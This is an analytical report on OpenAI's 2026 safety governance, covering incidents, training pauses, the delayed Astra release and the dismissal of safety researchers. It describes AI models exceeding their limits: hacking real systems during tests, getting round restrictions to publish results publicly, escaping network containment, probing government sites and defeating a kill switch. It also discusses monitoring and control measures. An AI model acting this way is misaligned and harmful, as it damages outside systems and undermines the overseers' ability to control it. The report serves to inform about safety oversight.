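OpenAI's remedy was to write clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. A company can adopt such rules whatever its reporting lines are. The rules suggest that OpenAI thought the problem was at least partly confusion over who could decide what.

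The outside investigation doesn't explain why staff let the evaluation continue in June. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, after the early warnings. The board may know more, because OpenAI (2026) said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review.

Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. 北京商报 (2026), a Beijing business newspaper, reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed three such incidents. These incidents make it less likely that OpenAI's management structure was the main cause of its breach.

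### The long-running model

On 20 July, the day before it admitted its part in the break-in, OpenAI described an earlier problem with a different model, built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, but during limited use by staff it also did things nobody wanted. For example, it was told to post some results only to an internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions and published the results on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour.

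OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. It then restored access for a limited number of staff. When it replayed some of the old tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

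Although the announcement came ten days after news of the merger, the pause almost certainly happened earlier, while Heidecke was still head of Safety Systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) dates the return of access to "several weeks" before the announcement. The pause is only weak evidence that safety had influence then, because stopping an internal experiment delayed no product.

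The episode also makes the July break-in harder to excuse. OpenAI had already learned that a persistent model may look for ways around its restrictions, and had built monitoring to catch this. It then tested other persistent models on hacking tasks without similar monitoring, which is a good example of poor coordination between safety and research.

### Astra in August

The merged organisation faced its first public test in August. On the night of the 6th, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next large model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. Michael Dalton,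 a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had said at a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

On 18 August OpenAI revealed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the break-in, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Her claim is consistent with OpenAI's handling of the long-running model, which it had only stopped staff from using.

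These measures took substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that monitoring an activity adds about a fifth to the computing power the activity uses. When it moved paused work to more secure systems, it prioritised safety and alignment work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported that resources had shifted towards safety. The Superalignment team had struggled to get computing power two years earlier, so the priority given to safety work is some of the best evidence that Chen's promise of influence was kept.

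The pause was still limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. Four days later it formally rated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. The formal rating therefore added little delay, and most of the delay followed from the provisional finding 25 days earlier.

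OpenAI had test results to support its decision. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of trials and that Astra never did. Someone who trusts these results will conclude that OpenAI found a danger, stopped, and fixed it, but a sceptic will object that OpenAI both ran the tests and decided which results were good enough.

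Astra was on the market by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing capacity.

OpenAI's actions in August are moderately strong evidence that safety had influence at the company, because it followed its written policy at considerable cost. They are much weaker evidence that the merger helped, because the policy would have required a slowdown whoever managed the safety staff, and the Hugging Face break-in had just made the danger obvious. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but that it had underscored their urgency.

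### The second training pause

In early September, Altman told staff that he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had acted alone and stopped training and evaluating its latest generation of models, as well as running them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called this the company's second such pause in three months.

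The accounts link the pause to two sets of events. KQED's headline refers to agents probing government websites, and The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) mentions growing reports of agents going rogue. 北京商报 describes a separate incident on 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones.

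In July OpenAI had taken about a week to learn what its agents had done. This time, according to 北京商报, its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* says in its headline that the "kill switch failed". If both accounts are right, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a problem but still couldn't reliably stop one.

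OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected training run. It planned to begin a new one with more alignment measures, although the old run already penalised this kind of escape. The incident was fairly minor, so abandoning the run suggests that the company had become less tolerant of such behaviour since June, when on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert.

### A flagship model held back

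On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

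OpenAI's decision to hold back its flagship model is the strongest evidence in the period that safety had influence. Critics of the merger expected the new structure to fail when someone found a fault late and had to ask for a delay. In this case, the fault was found close to a major event, and OpenAI delayed the model under the merged structure.

OpenAI had other reasons to cancel the release, though. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that the company cancelled it because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Customers would have disliked that too, so product managers may have needed little persuading. OpenAI also had another model to show at the conference, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price. Computing capacity was already short, so a cheaper model may have been convenient.

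Politics could also have mattered, because a company has something to gain from showing restraint before a meeting with the president. AI executives, including Brockman, were due to meet President Trump on the day of the conference, while technology companies were under pressure over misuse of their models. They signed a voluntary safety pledge that week.

OpenAI didn't say in its announcements who made the August and September decisions. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the August pause to reporters, and Jain explained the September delay. The decisions may have come from Altman or the board's committee, or Jain may have persuaded Mia Glaese and Chen to make them. Only the last possibility would show that safety staff had gained influence by working inside research.

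### Complaints and exits

Employees told Wired in August about pressure to ship products. Boaz Barak, who reportedly helped lead the Safety Advisory Group, called for a change in the company's culture. His criticism counts for more than an anonymous complaint because his group reviews the company's most dangerous models. But staff had described similar pressure in 2024, when Safety Systems was still separate from research. The complaints suggest that the merger had not solved the problem by August, but they are only weak evidence that it had made the problem worse.

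When Sandhini Agarwal left in July, OpenAI lost a former chair of that group who knew both the tests and the process for acting on their results. The departure of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, is harder to connect with decisions about models. The reporting ties neither exit to the merger, and the two are very weak evidence of a dispute over safety.

With Heidecke gone and Dylan Scandinaro no longer head of preparedness, OpenAI made its decisions on Astra without several people who had recently led its safety work, but it still slowed the model down. Either the remaining staff had enough influence, or the written rules and the shock of July made up for the lost experience.

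David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic is better evidence than either exit, because he had written many of OpenAI's safety reports and gave a reason for leaving, the rush from one launch to the next. He resigned in the autumn, so the August pause did not keep him. But he spent most of his time at the company before the merger, and his complaint about its culture is at least partly about that period. The essay is moderate evidence that safety has too little influence at OpenAI, but weak evidence about whether that influence fell after July.

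### Three safety researchers dismissed

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and described a pattern of misconduct. The allegations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

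A week later the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They wrote that communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that they also warned of a "chilling" effect. They accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests above safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI answered that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

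Their public posts give some support to OpenAI's denial. All three had written about the dangers of AI in the weeks before their dismissal. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him about three weeks later. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10% on 10 September, but other AI employees were making similar statements at the time, so alarming opinions alone probably don't explain why OpenAI chose these three.

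The three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to the headline of Forlini's article. This gives more reason for concern, because they may have known a good deal about failures that embarrassed the company. But people with such knowledge are also more likely to handle confidential material, so taking part in the investigation fits both sides' accounts.

The dismissals could reduce independence even if OpenAI was right about the facts. An evaluator who isn't sure what she may tell an outside assessor will probably say less, and the assessor will then miss things that only staff know. California's whistleblower law probably wouldn't help her much, because it doesn't protect her for warning outside assessors. The pilots for outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November created an approved way to share information with them, but the company decides much of what they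 receive.

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, evidently thinking that these bodies might listen. But they made their appeal after losing their jobs, and a current employee would need far more courage to do the same.

This is moderate evidence that safety staff lost some independence in the autumn. It is weaker evidence that the merger was the cause, since a company with a separate safety group would also have to decide what its staff may share with outsiders, and could enforce those rules just as harshly.

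### Saachi Jain's position

In August, OpenAI called Jain "our head of safety", which left unclear whether she was still the interim head. On 28 September Beaumont gave her title as head of safety systems, without "interim", so OpenAI had probably made the appointment permanent by then. But reporters often shorten titles, and neither description was an announcement of the change.

Her part in the September delay may matter more than her title. A head of safety who publicly explains why the company is holding back its flagship model has some standing there, even with two managers between her and Altman. But OpenAI is unlikely to ask her to announce an objection it has overruled, so the public will mostly hear about cases where the company agreed with her.
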